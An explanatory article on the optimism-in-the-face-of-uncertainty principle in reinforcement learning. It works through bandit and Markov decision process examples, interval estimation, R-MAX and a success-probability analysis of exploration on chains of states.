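# Optimism in the face of uncertainty: why trying every action early helps guarantee learning performance

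## What does a trial-and-error learner have to find out, and how does it get stuck?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn to act well by trial and error. An agent is usually a computer program that acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts what it does next. Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a rule for choosing which actions to try. The agent assumes that an action it knows little about is good until evidence shows otherwise. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, called the rule a useful heuristic. The difficulty it addresses arises even in problems with only two actions.

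### States, actions and policies

On each step, the agent observes the current state of its environment and chooses an action, then receives a reward and enters a new state. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 units and lands in state 15. Its next action returns it to state 65, where it takes action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 units and lands in state 44. Because the same action in the same state can have different outcomes, the agent learns little from a single trial. Kaelbling and colleagues do assume, however, that the probabilities of these outcomes stay fixed.

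Suppose a commuter new to London wants to find the quickest way to work. Each morning she picks one of several complete routes, whose journey times vary from day to day. This is a bandit problem, a decision problem with a single state in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", which is also why the actions are often called arms. The average reward of action a is written μ(a). An action's gap is the difference between the best average reward and its own, so a route that takes four minutes longer on average than the quickest has a gap of four minutes.

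Now suppose she decides at every station which line to board. Each choice affects where she will be next, and a slow first train may lead to a fast connection. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. R(s, a) is the average immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is then s′. A state and one action available in it form a state-action pair, such as "at Green Park, take the Victoria line". A bandit problem is an MDP with one state.

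A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value of a state, or of a state-action pair, is the total future reward that the agent can expect from there under a given policy. To keep that total finite when the task never ends, theorists often multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Write V(s) for the value of state s under the best possible policy, and Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in s and following the best policy afterwards. The two fit together:

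Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum runs over next states s′ and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) available in s.

An agent that knew Q for every state-action pair could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state. With S states and A actions in each, there are S × A unknown values to learn. A learning agent has only estimates of these values, and how reliable each estimate is depends largely on n(s, a), the number of times the agent has tried that pair.

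### Only the chosen action shows its result

The agent learns the result of the action it took, but not which action would have been best. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) illustrates this by contrasting a news site with an investor. A news site that shows a visitor one headline finds out whether the visitor clicks on it, but learns nothing about the headlines it didn't show. Like the commuter, it has data only about what it tried. An investor who buys one stock can still look up how all the others moved that day, so she can compare every option regardless of which one she chose.

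Each choice therefore earns a reward and also determines what the agent learns. Exploitation means using what the agent already knows, and exploration means gathering new knowledge. The two conflict whenever the action that looks best is not the one the agent knows least about.

People also explore too little. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied London Underground commuters around a strike on 5 and 6 February 2014, which closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the time. They used travel-card records to follow people who had used the network on every ordinary working morning of a four-week period. After the stations reopened, some commuters kept to the route they had found during the strike, although their old one was available again. The new routes had been available before the strike, but these commuters tried them only when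 it disrupted their usual ones. Larcom, Rauch and Willems estimate that a significant fraction of commuters had not been travelling on their best route. The effect was stronger where the schematic tube map distorts distances more. The estimate relies on revealed preference, since the commuters who switched presumably liked the new route better.

### How a greedy agent gets stuck

The obvious way to act on estimates is to be greedy and take the action with the highest current estimate. For example, an agent might face a bandit problem with two actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of getting a 1 is 0.5 for one action and 0.6 for the other. The agent tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. The first two trials have four possible outcomes.

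| Result of the 0.5 action | Result of the 0.6 action | Probability | What the greedy agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | Takes the worse action for ever |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | Takes the better action for ever |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | Settles on whichever action pays first |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | May switch for a while, and can settle on either |

The top row shows the classic failure. The better action has an average of 0 from its single trial. The worse one has an average of 1, which will drift down towards 0.5 as the agent repeats it but can never reach 0 because it includes one payoff, so the agent never tries the better action again. It then loses 0.1 per step on average. This opening has probability 0.2, so the expected loss is at least 0.02 per step. Over 10,000 steps, the agent loses about 200 units in expectation, or about 1,000 in a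 run that starts this way. The full expected loss is higher because the agent can also settle on the worse action after either of the two tied openings. If it breaks ties at random, the 0–0 opening alone adds about 0.009 per step.

Collecting more of the same data does not help the agent, however long it runs. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) explains why using the idea of a decoy. A decoy is a false account of the rewards that is right about the inferior action's own reward but makes that action the best one. In the example, "the actions give rewards of 0.5 and 0.3" is a decoy. It correctly predicts what the agent sees when it repeats the 0.5 action, so those observations never count against it. The paper proves that if there are finitely many candidate reward functions and the agent starts with one trial of each action, greedy choice has some chance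 of getting stuck forever whenever a decoy exists. The expected loss then grows at least as fast as the product of the probability of getting stuck, the reward gap and the number of steps.

Greedy choice works when there is no decoy. If the agent had known in advance that the two payoff probabilities add up to 1.1, it could have worked out that one is 0.6 after learning that the other is 0.5. But Slivkins and colleagues also show that nearly any sensible method succeeds in such cases, so this success reflects how easy the problems are more than any merit of greedy choice.

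Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a similar example where one action always gives a reward of 0.5, the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and the greedy agent gets stuck with probability 1/4. They attribute this to missing feedback. If the agent saw the reward of every action on every step, as the investor does, its averages would converge to the true mean rewards and choosing greedily would work well.

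This failure matters more in some problems than in others. In *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021) take payoff probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and put the chance of missing the better action at at least 1 in 100. If the agent breaks ties at random, the chance is still small, closer to 1 in 50, but an agent that misses the better action loses 0.8 per step on average. They also defend greedy choice when there are very many actions and little time. If many actions are nearly as good as the best, a greedy agent soon finds one of them, while a method that explores deliberately is still in its opening trials. For example, a commuter with a thousand possible routes and one month in London should probably not try them all.

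### Random trials as a remedy

The simplest fix is to make the agent occasionally try other actions. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent makes the greedy choice on most steps but picks an action at random on a small fraction ε of them, so it never abandons any action for good. With ε = 0.1, an agent stuck on the 0.5 action will try the 0.6 action about once every 20 steps, and its average for that action will eventually rise toward its true value.

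The random trials never stop, though. Even after the agent has identified the better action, half of its random trials go to the worse one, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 per step. That is less than the greedy agent's expected loss, but it also goes on for ever. Kaelbling and colleagues object that the method is no more likely to test a promising alternative than a clearly hopeless one. Adding a third action that never gives a reward raises the expected loss to about 0.023 per step, roughly six-sevenths of which comes from re-testing that action.

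The agent can avoid this perpetual loss by lowering ε as it gains experience. Slivkins shows that if ε falls roughly as one over the cube root of the number of steps, the total loss over T steps grows as T to the power 2/3, up to logarithmic factors. Taking eight times as many steps then increases the total loss only about fourfold, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But the schedule still ignores the rewards the agent has observed, which Slivkins calls a big flaw. The optimism principle instead directs trials to the actions the agent has little evidence about. Undirected trials are a worse problem when there are many states, because the agent may need exponentially many steps to find a long sequence of correct actions by chance.

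### Three ways to score a learner

So far, "doing well" has meant losing little reward, but there are other standards. Kaelbling and colleagues describe several measures of learning performance and call them incompatible. Most of the theory uses three of these measures, one of them in a later form.

Convergence in the limit means that the agent's behaviour eventually becomes optimal. The greedy agent fails this test, and so does an epsilon-greedy agent that never lowers ε. The test doesn't measure how long convergence takes, so an agent may act badly for a million steps and still pass. The 1996 survey called such guarantees "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", and noted that one might prefer an agent that quickly reaches 99% of the optimum and stays there.

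Sample complexity measures this delay. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data an agent must collect to learn successfully. Here, sample complexity means the number of steps on which the agent acts worse than the optimum by more than a chosen tolerance, ε. This ε is unrelated to the exploration fraction, which is written with the same symbol. A typical guarantee, called PAC for "probably approximately correct", is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of such steps stays below a bound that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions and with 1/ε. These steps count whenever they occur, whereas the older PAC framework for supervised learning ignored mistakes during an initial training period. Kaelbling and colleagues thought that exemption inappropriate for an agent with a long working life.

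However, the count includes only mistakes larger than the tolerance, and they all count the same regardless of size. In the two-action example, the stuck greedy agent is counted as making a mistake on every step if the tolerance is 0.05, but on none if it is 0.15. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) note in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that, in practice, many algorithms with PAC guarantees stop learning once they have found a policy within the tolerance, and may then remain slightly suboptimal forever.

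Regret is the reward lost by learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. In a bandit problem, it is the sum of the gaps of the actions taken over all T steps. It needs no tolerance, and it counts every mistake in proportion to its size. The usual aim is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step tends to zero. The greedy agent does not achieve this, because its expected regret is at least 0.02T. Because regret is a sum, it does not distinguish a few large mistakes from many small ones. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where rare severe complications could add up to the same regret as frequent mild side effects. Expected regret also averages over runs, so it combines the fifth of greedy agents that get stuck at once with the ones that were lucky.

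Doing well on one measure of performance does not guarantee doing well on the others. Dann and colleagues prove that, when the tolerance is small enough, no algorithm can both keep expected regret growing more slowly than T and make only finitely many mistakes in every two-action bandit problem with 0-or-1 payoffs. For example, an agent might face actions that pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and give up the second after finitely many trials. If the second probability were 0.7 instead, the early trials could still come out the same way, and the agent would then give up the better action and lose 0.1 per step from then on. To keep expected regret growing more slowly than T, the agent must keep returning to every action, less and less often but without ever stopping, and each return to a worse action adds a mistake.

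## What is the optimism principle, and how does it make an agent try every action?

In the remedy that Kaelbling and colleagues described in 1996, the agent is still greedy but starts with "strongly optimistic prior beliefs" about every action, so it needs strong negative evidence before it gives one up. An untried action looks at least as good as any the agent has tried, so a greedy agent will try it.

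Kaelbling and colleagues' survey separates bandit methods into formally justified and ad hoc ones, and lists optimism as ad hoc, alongside epsilon-greedy exploration. The justified methods, such as using Bayesian reasoning to work out the best strategy for a fixed number of trials, did not carry over directly to problems where actions have delayed effects. The ad hoc methods did, but without any guarantee, and they thought these methods were "rarely, if ever, the best choice". The first proofs of efficient learning in MDPs came two years after the survey.

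The idea predates the 1996 survey by several years. Moore and Atkeson used the phrase "optimism in the face of uncertainty" in *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning* and credited the approach to two 1990 works, Kaelbling's doctoral thesis and a paper by Richard Sutton. The survey cites both lines of work, along with Jürgen Schmidhuber's curiosity-driven exploration and Moore and Atkeson's algorithm, prioritized sweeping.

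Thrun (1992), in *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, divided exploration methods into undirected and directed ones. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that an undirected method picks exploratory actions at random, while a directed method uses the agent's records, such as which state-action pairs it has seldom visited. Optimism is a directed method. Amin and colleagues distinguish it from purely curiosity-driven methods, in which the task's reward does not influence what the agent explores.

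### A worked example with three actions

Suppose three actions always give rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, respectively. After trying an action, the agent moves its estimate for that action halfway to the reward it received. Every estimate starts at 1, the highest reward any action could give, and the agent breaks ties in favour of the action listed first.

| Trial | Action taken | Estimate for the 0.2 action | Estimate for the 0.5 action | Estimate for the 0.8 action |
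|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 action | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 action | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 action | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 action | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Each disappointing reward lowers one estimate and leaves the untried actions with the highest estimates. By the third trial, the agent has tried every action. It then stays with the best one, whose estimate keeps falling towards 0.8 but never drops to 0.75. The agent loses 0.6 on the first trial, 0.3 on the second, and nothing after that.

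If the estimates start at 0 instead, the agent tries the 0.2 action, raises its estimate to 0.1 and never tries the other two, because their estimates stay at 0. It loses 0.6 on every step, so after two steps it has lost more than the optimistic agent ever will.

If the starting estimates are only a little optimistic, the agent may never try some actions. If every estimate starts at 0.3, trying the first action lowers its estimate to 0.25, and trying the second raises its estimate to 0.4. The agent then keeps choosing the second action and never tries the third. Any starting value above 0.5 would have made it try every action in this problem, but the agent doesn't have that information in advance. The safe choice is to start every estimate at the highest reward that any action could give.

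Too much optimism slows learning but doesn't prevent it. If the estimates start at 100, the agent takes the worst action eight times and the middle one nine times before it settles on the best, for a total loss of 7.5 instead of 0.9. *The Many Faces of Optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) mentions the long time needed to correct estimates that start far too high as a disadvantage of the method.

The agent may also return to an action it has already tried. If the best action gave a reward of 0.7, its estimate would fall from 0.85 to 0.775 and then to 0.7375, below the middle action's 0.75. The agent would then try the middle action once more, which would lower that action's estimate to 0.625, and choose the best action from then on.

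### When the best action is unlucky

The rewards in that example never vary. Kaelbling and colleagues warned that when rewards vary, there is still "a measurable danger of starving an optimal but unlucky action", although the risk can be made as small as one likes.

To see both the danger and the cure, suppose that a steady action always pays 0.5, while a variable one pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The agent now uses plain averages, but it begins by crediting each action with m imaginary trials that all paid 1. After n real trials with a total reward of x, its estimate for an action is

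(m + x) / (m + n).

The estimate for the steady action falls towards 0.5 but never reaches it. The agent therefore abandons the variable action permanently only if that action's estimate falls to 0.5 or below, which happens once its failures outnumber its successes by m. The chance that this ever happens is (0.2/0.8)^m, or (1/4)^m, so the agent abandons the better action in a quarter of runs with one imaginary success and in about one run in a thousand with five.

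How strongly the agent reacts to each new reward matters as much as where its estimates start. The halfway rule from the three-action example would do much worse here. The estimate for the variable action would stay at 1 until its first failure, which is bound to come eventually, and then drop to 0.5. By then the steady action's estimate would be above 0.5 and would stay there, so the agent would never choose the variable action again, even though it is the better one.

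### Interval estimation

Kaelbling's own method, interval estimation, makes the amount of optimism depend on the amount of data. It uses a confidence interval, a range that should contain an action's true average with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Kaelbling (1994), in *Associative Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the rule for rewards of 1 or 0. The agent records how often it has tried each action and how often the action paid, computes the interval, and takes the action whose interval has the highest upper end. With n trials and a success rate of p, the upper end is

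[p + z²/(2n) + z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The number z sets how wide the interval is and is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval for an untried action has an upper end of 1. A higher confidence level widens every interval and makes the agent explore more.

This rule keeps the agent from getting stuck on the 0.5 action, as the greedy agent did in the earlier two-action problem. After the 0.6 action fails on its only trial, the upper end of its confidence interval with z = 1.96 is still 0.79. The agent then tries the 0.5 action for a while. If that action succeeds in four of eight trials, for example, its upper end falls to 0.78, and the agent returns to the 0.6 action.

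The agent can also choose an action with a poorer record. An action that has succeeded in 5 of 10 trials has an upper end of 0.76, while one that has succeeded in 65 of 100 has an upper end of 0.74. The agent picks the first because, with fewer trials, its success rate is more uncertain.

### Reward or information

Kaelbling pointed out that an action's upper end can be high either because the agent has little information about the action or because it has information that the action is good. Taking the action with the highest upper end is useful in both cases.

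Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, make the argument more precise. Suppose that every interval really does contain the true average of its action. The upper end for the best action is then at least as high as the best action's true average. The agent chose the action with the highest upper end of all, so that upper end is at least as high too. The true average of the chosen action lies somewhere in its own interval, so it can fall short of the best by no more than the width of that interval:

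best average − chosen action's average ≤ width of the chosen action's interval.

If the chosen action's interval is narrow, the action is nearly as good as the best one. If the interval is wide, the action may be poor, but repeated trials will narrow the interval. The agent therefore can't keep making large mistakes with the same action, whereas an agent that picks actions at random can, because it doesn't use the results to choose.

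The argument depends on the intervals containing the actions' true success rates. If the 0.6 action fails on all of its first four trials, which has a probability of about 1 in 40, its upper end falls to 0.49. The upper end for the 0.5 action settles towards 0.5, so the agent may never try the 0.6 action again. Kaelbling and colleagues warned about this starvation, and Kaelbling's own claim that the method finds the best action in the long run requires the agent to keep trying every action. One solution is to widen the intervals slowly over time, so that even an action with a terrible record eventually becomes worth another trial. UCB1, the best-known bandit algorithm of this kind, does this.

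Statisticians had reached a similar idea earlier. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) credits Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins with introducing upper confidence bounds in 1985, in a study of how slowly regret can grow. An upper confidence bound is the highest plausible average for an action, given the data so far. Kaelbling's method estimates the same quantity with the upper end of its interval.

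### Three ways to be optimistic

**Optimistic initial values**, used in the three-action example, are the simplest form of optimism. In an MDP, the estimates have to start higher because they stand for total future reward. If no single reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the total can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the agent starts every estimate at 100. This method needs no trial counts and no model of the environment.

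The weakness of initial values is that they wear off at a rate unrelated to how uncertain the agent still is. With m imaginary successes, the estimate from the unlucky-action example equals the observed average plus

m(1 − average) / (m + n).

Once n is large, four times as many trials cut this extra amount to about a quarter but only halve the typical error in the average. Because the optimism shrinks faster than the uncertainty, the agent can stop trying an action while still underrating it.

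With **exploration bonuses**, the agent averages the rewards it has received and adds a separate bonus that depends on how much data it has on the pair. In interval estimation, the bonus is the distance from the average to the upper end of the interval, so it shrinks at about the same rate as the average's error.

Sutton based the bonus on time instead. His Dyna systems learn a model of their environment and train on it between real steps. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, the bonus is a small constant times the square root of the number of steps since the agent last tried a state-action pair. It grows until the agent tries the pair again, then drops to zero. This suits an environment that may change and make old knowledge unreliable.

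Sutton tested the bonus in two mazes that changed partway through. In the first, he blocked a short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Versions of Dyna with and without the bonus both found the new route after about 800 further steps. In the second, he left the old path open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps, and only the version with the bonus found it. An agent soon notices when its path is blocked because it stops getting rewards. A shortcut has no effect on an agent that keeps to its old route, just as the London commuters' better routes made no difference to them until the strike. Before the shortcut opened, the agent with the bonus earned slightly less reward because it kept checking paths that had not changed. Sutton noted that in an environment that never changes, the version with the bonus would eventually do worse.

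**Acting on the most favourable plausible model** is the most general form. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it, the agent works out which environments are consistent with its data, picks the one in which it could do best, and takes the action that would be optimal there. In a bandit problem, this means using upper confidence bounds, since in the most favourable environment every action has the highest average reward that the data allow. In an MDP, the agent can also be optimistic about where its actions lead. The commuter's few journeys might be consistent with a train that is late one day in three or one day in ten. She would plan her route as if the train were late one day in ten, and learn how often it is late by taking it.

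These forms overlap. The imaginary successes work as initial values, but we can also write them as a bonus, as in the formula above, or describe them as a favourable model built from invented data.

### How planning sends the agent to untried pairs

In a bandit problem, every action is available on every step, but in an MDP, the agent may have to travel through many familiar states to reach an action it has never tried. The agent's optimism about that action therefore also has to raise the estimated value of the steps that lead there.

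The equation for Q in the previous section does this, because the value of a pair depends on the value of the next state. If an untried action in that state has a high estimate, the state has a high value, and so does any pair that leads to it. As a planning agent applies the equation repeatedly, these high values spread back one step at a time until they reach the agent's current state. The greedy action there is then the first step towards the untried action.

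Suppose a corridor has ten states, with a goal at the far end. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, and the agent does not know which is which. An agent that chooses at random needs ten correct choices in a row, which takes 2,046 steps on average.

An optimistic agent assumes that any untried action leads straight to the goal. It takes each backward action at most once, because one trial is enough to learn where the action leads. Walking to the k-th state and being sent back takes k steps, so trying all ten backward actions takes at most 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps. The final run to the goal adds ten, for at most 65 in total. With twenty states, the optimistic agent needs at most 230 steps, while the random one needs about 2.1 million on average. Kaelbling and colleagues, citing Steven Whitehead, report that on a chain of n states the number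 of steps grows as 2^n with random exploration, but only as about n² when the agent assumes that untried actions lead to the goal.

Their survey also shows how much planning can help equally optimistic agents. Three methods learned a maze of 3,277 states, all treating any unvisited state as a goal. Q-learning, which updates only the state-action pair the agent has just tried, needed 531,000 steps to find the best policy. Dyna needed 62,000, and prioritized sweeping, which plans first for the states whose values are likely to change most, needed 28,000. Planning spreads information about real rewards as well as optimistic value estimates, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the faster learning.

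Planning without enough optimism can fail too. Moore and Atkeson tested several methods on finding the shortest path for a rod that had to slide and turn through a maze. The problem had 15,000 potential states. Within 200,000 steps, neither Q-learning nor a version of Dyna without Moore and Atkeson's optimistic rule had moved the rod even a quarter of the way to the goal. An optimistic version of Dyna found the best path after 55,000 steps, and prioritized sweeping, which used the same kind of optimism, found it after 14,000.

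Szita and Lőrincz point out that planning can also erase optimism. A planner recalculates every value from the agent's model, so the initial values matter less with each recalculation. If it continues until the values stop changing, the initial optimism disappears. But the agent can't just plan less, because it needs planning to spread the effects of real rewards quickly.

They solve this by putting the optimism into the model. They add an imaginary state, called the "Garden of Eden", where the agent would receive the maximum reward forever. Before the agent starts, its model contains one imaginary trial of every state-action pair, each leading to Eden. After n real trials of a pair, the model gives Eden a probability of 1/(n + 1). Planning now spreads the optimism instead of wiping it out, and only real experience can reduce it. R-MAX, an earlier algorithm, uses a similar imaginary state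 but assumes with certainty that a pair leads there until the agent has tried the pair many times.

The argument that the agent gains either reward or information then applies to whole plans. Szita and Lőrincz explain that in R-MAX, the best policy in the optimistic model is either nearly optimal in the real environment or takes the agent somewhere it does not yet know well.

An optimistic agent does not always try every action. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 per step and γ = 0.99, so an untried state-action pair is worth at most 100. If the agent must take ten steps without reward to reach the pair, it is worth at most about 90 from where the agent stands. An agent that can earn 0.8 per step by staying put expects a discounted total of 80, so it goes to try the pair. An agent that can earn 0.95 per step expects 95, so it stays. Staying is the right choice because even earning the maximum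 reward forever after the journey would be worth less.

Prior knowledge can rule out more of these trips. In a maze, no path to the goal can be shorter than the distance along the grid with all the walls removed. Moore and Atkeson used that distance to limit how good an untried state could look, and their agent found the best path without exploring the whole maze. They also suggested a stricter limit for tasks where a solution within 50% of the optimum is good enough. It treats the goal as twice that distance away.

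## Why does success depend on visiting the relevant state-action pairs?

An optimistic agent loses nothing by skipping an untried state-action pair if even the best possible outcome there would not make up for the reward given up to reach it. But it may lose a lot of reward if it never finds a valuable pair, or gives up on one after a few unlucky trials. The classical guarantee for learning in MDPs avoids this problem by assuming that the agent keeps trying every pair forever.

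### Convergence after infinitely many visits

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps one estimate Q(s, a) for each state-action pair and needs no model of the environment. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and lands in state s′, it updates the estimate for that pair:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards its new target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Suppose the current estimate is 60, the action pays nothing, the best estimate in the next state is 80, and γ = 0.9. The target is 72, so with α = 0.5 the estimate rises to 66. The exact equation for Q averages over all possible next states, while this rule uses only the one that the agent happened to reach.

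Kaelbling and colleagues cite proofs that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers α at a suitable rate, for example by setting it to 1/k on the k-th trial of a pair. If the agent stopped trying a pair, the estimate for that pair would stay at its last value, even if that value was wrong. If α never fell, random outcomes would keep shifting the estimate. The proofs hold for any method of choosing actions that tries every pair infinitely often.

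The theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit, so it puts no bound on how long convergence takes. However many steps we fix in advance, the agent may finish them without trying some pairs, and its estimates for those pairs will still be at their starting values.

### The chance of success with a finite budget

Zhang, Tang and Yao (2016), in *Success Probability of Exploration*, asked how likely a particular agent is to succeed in a particular environment within a given number of steps. The agent explores and then outputs a policy. The run succeeds if that policy's value is within a chosen tolerance of the optimum in every state. Because the agent outputs only one policy per run, its chance of success is the sum of its chances of outputting each policy that meets this criterion.

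Consider one such policy, π. It uses one pair in each state, namely the state and the action that π takes there. If the agent has tried every one of these pairs at least once, Zhang and colleagues say that a "traverse event" has occurred for π. They prove that

Pr(output π) = Pr(traverse event) × Pr(output π, given the traverse event).

Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent never includes an untried pair in its final policy. In a run without a traverse event, π uses at least one pair that the agent has never tried, so the run cannot output π. Every run that outputs π therefore has a traverse event, and the probability of such a run is the product above.

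The chance of outputting π therefore can't be higher than the chance of the traverse event. If the agent tries all of π's pairs in only a third of its runs, it can output π in at most a third of them, even with perfect planning.

The proof depends mainly on this assumption. It applies only to the final policy, so the agent can still choose untried actions while it explores, as optimistic agents do all the time. Zhang and colleagues defend it by arguing that an agent with no information about a pair has no idea how good that pair is. But the assumption rules out both lucky guesses and inference, as in the earlier bandit problem where the agent knew the sum of the two payoff probabilities. Zhang and colleagues accept that it fails when the agent has prior knowledge or generalises from similar states.

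Zhang and colleagues use this result to explain why so many exploration methods rely on optimism. The agent doesn't know in advance which policy is best, so it can't target only that policy's state-action pairs. If it tries every reachable pair several times before judging any of them, it will often cover the best policy's pairs. Epsilon-greedy agents are more likely to miss some of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such agents often work in practice, but attribute this largely to prior knowledge, well-designed features, generalisation and nearly deterministic environments.

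This is an argument for systematic exploration, and optimism is one way to get it. Any other rule that made the agent try each state-action pair several times would make the traverse event just as likely.

### A chain of forty states

Zhang and colleagues calculate the probability of a traverse event for a chain of n states. The agent starts in state 1, and the only large reward is in state n, the goal. In every other state, the forward action moves the agent to the next state with probability p and otherwise leaves it where it is. A second action moves it backwards. In state 1, this backward action gives a small reward, so an agent that has never seen the goal may stay there.

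Their R-MAX-based agent tries every action m times in each state it reaches. When it finishes with a state, it goes to the nearest state where some action still needs more trials. Once no such states are left, it stops exploring and follows the policy that looks best on its data.

If the forward action fails m times in a row in some state, the agent concludes that the action leads nowhere. It never learns that there are more states beyond, so it doesn't try again. The probability of m failures in a row is (1 − p)^m. To reach the goal, the agent must avoid such a streak in each of n − 1 states, and the probability of that is

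[1 − (1 − p)^m]^(n − 1).

With 40 states and p = 0.3, this gives the following results.

| Trials per action (m) | Chance of getting past one state | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.2% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 33% |
| 15 | 99.5% | 83% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% |

With five trials per action, the agent gets stuck in any one state only about one time in six, but it has 39 states to get past. A few more trials make a large difference because the chance of getting stuck falls exponentially with m, the number of trials per action. That chance never reaches zero, so no finite number of trials makes success certain. For a 95% chance of reaching the goal, the agent needs 19 trials per action if the chain has 40 states, and only 26 if it has 400.

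The number of steps needed to explore depends heavily on what the backward action does. By Zhang and colleagues' formulas, an agent with m = 15 that reaches the goal takes about 2,600 steps to finish exploring a 40-state chain if the backward action moves it back by one state. If the backward action returns it to the start, it takes about 40,000 steps, most of them spent walking back to where it was. In both cases the number of steps is roughly proportional to m, so doubling m from 10 to 20 roughly doubles the steps, but it raises the chance of reaching the goal from 33% to 97%. Two separate runs with m = 10 would have only a 55% chance of reaching it at least once.

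Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on four types of chain. The types differed in whether the backward action moved the agent one state back or all the way to the start, and in whether the agent stayed at the goal after collecting the reward or returned to the start. They ran each type 1,000 times for each value of m from 5 to 15, with n = 40 and p = 0.3. The proportion of runs that reached the goal was close to the formula for all four types, and a statistical test found no significant difference. With m fixed at 10, the proportion fell from 0.77 for chains of 10 states to 0.18 for chains of 60. The formula also held when p varied from state to state between 0.3 and 0.7.

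We should expect such close agreement because the formula follows directly from how the agent works, but it doesn't apply to every optimistic agent. For example, an agent that slowly widens its confidence intervals would eventually retry a forward action that had failed ten times in a row.

The results for small m matter in practice, however, because according to Zhang and colleagues, people who use R-MAX usually set m between 10 and 20, regardless of the size of the problem. The theoretical guarantee for R-MAX doesn't cover these agents, since it requires m to grow with the size of the problem. On a long chain, m = 10 can easily be too small.

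### Covering the right pairs and learning enough about them

Trying every relevant pair once is not enough. In the two-action bandit problem with payoff probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the greedy agent tried both actions at the start of every run, so a traverse event always occurred. It still settled on the worse action in more than a fifth of runs, because one trial of each action gave it too little information.

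Zhang and colleagues also measured how often their agent chose the right policy. They used chains of 20 states with p = 0.5, and raised the small reward at the start until it was almost as attractive as the goal. To choose correctly, the agent's estimate of the value of heading for the goal had to be more than 99.3% of the true value. The four types of chain have the same chance of a traverse event, so any difference in success between them had to come from what the agent did with its data.

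The agent almost always succeeded when it could stay at the goal and a backward action returned it to the start. It succeeded notably less often when collecting the goal reward sent it back to the start. The value of the goal then depends much more on how long each journey takes, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter more.

Surprisingly, for the same m, the agent did better when a backward action sent it to the start than when the action only moved the agent back one state. After being sent to the start, the agent had to repeat the forward actions many times to get back, which improved its estimates of them. It also needed far more steps, so chains with these resets are still harder to explore.

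However, an agent may not need to visit every state. Zhang and colleagues define success as having a near-optimal policy in all states, including those a good policy never enters. A commuter who travels from Brixton to Green Park doesn't need to know the best train from Heathrow. Kakade's sample complexity is less strict because it counts mistakes only in the states the agent visits. An agent can therefore have a low sample complexity without finding a policy that is near-optimal everywhere.

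An example from Zhang and colleagues supports this narrower view of coverage. They took a maze with traps, where the best path ran through 11 cells and about half of the positions lay off it. They analysed the path as a chain of 11 states and ignored every other cell. They still predicted the agent's estimates of the starting cell's value fairly accurately, though they slightly underestimated the spread.

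They could leave those cells out because they had the map. They chose the path by hand and had no general method for reducing an environment to a chain. The agent doesn't know which pairs are relevant until it has explored, so it has to try many that turn out not to matter.

### How long random exploration takes

If the forward action always works and the wrong action returns the agent to the start, the chain becomes a longer version of the corridor in the previous section. The cost of random exploration there follows from a short calculation. Let E(k) be the average number of steps that an agent choosing at random takes to reach state k. From state k, it moves on to state k + 1 half the time and has to start again the other half, so

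E(k + 1) = E(k) + 1 + ½ E(k + 1), which gives E(k + 1) = 2E(k) + 2.

Since E(1) = 0, the averages for the next three states are 2, 6 and 14, and in general E(n) = 2^n − 2. Reaching state 40 takes about 1.1 trillion steps on average, or about 35,000 years at one step per second.

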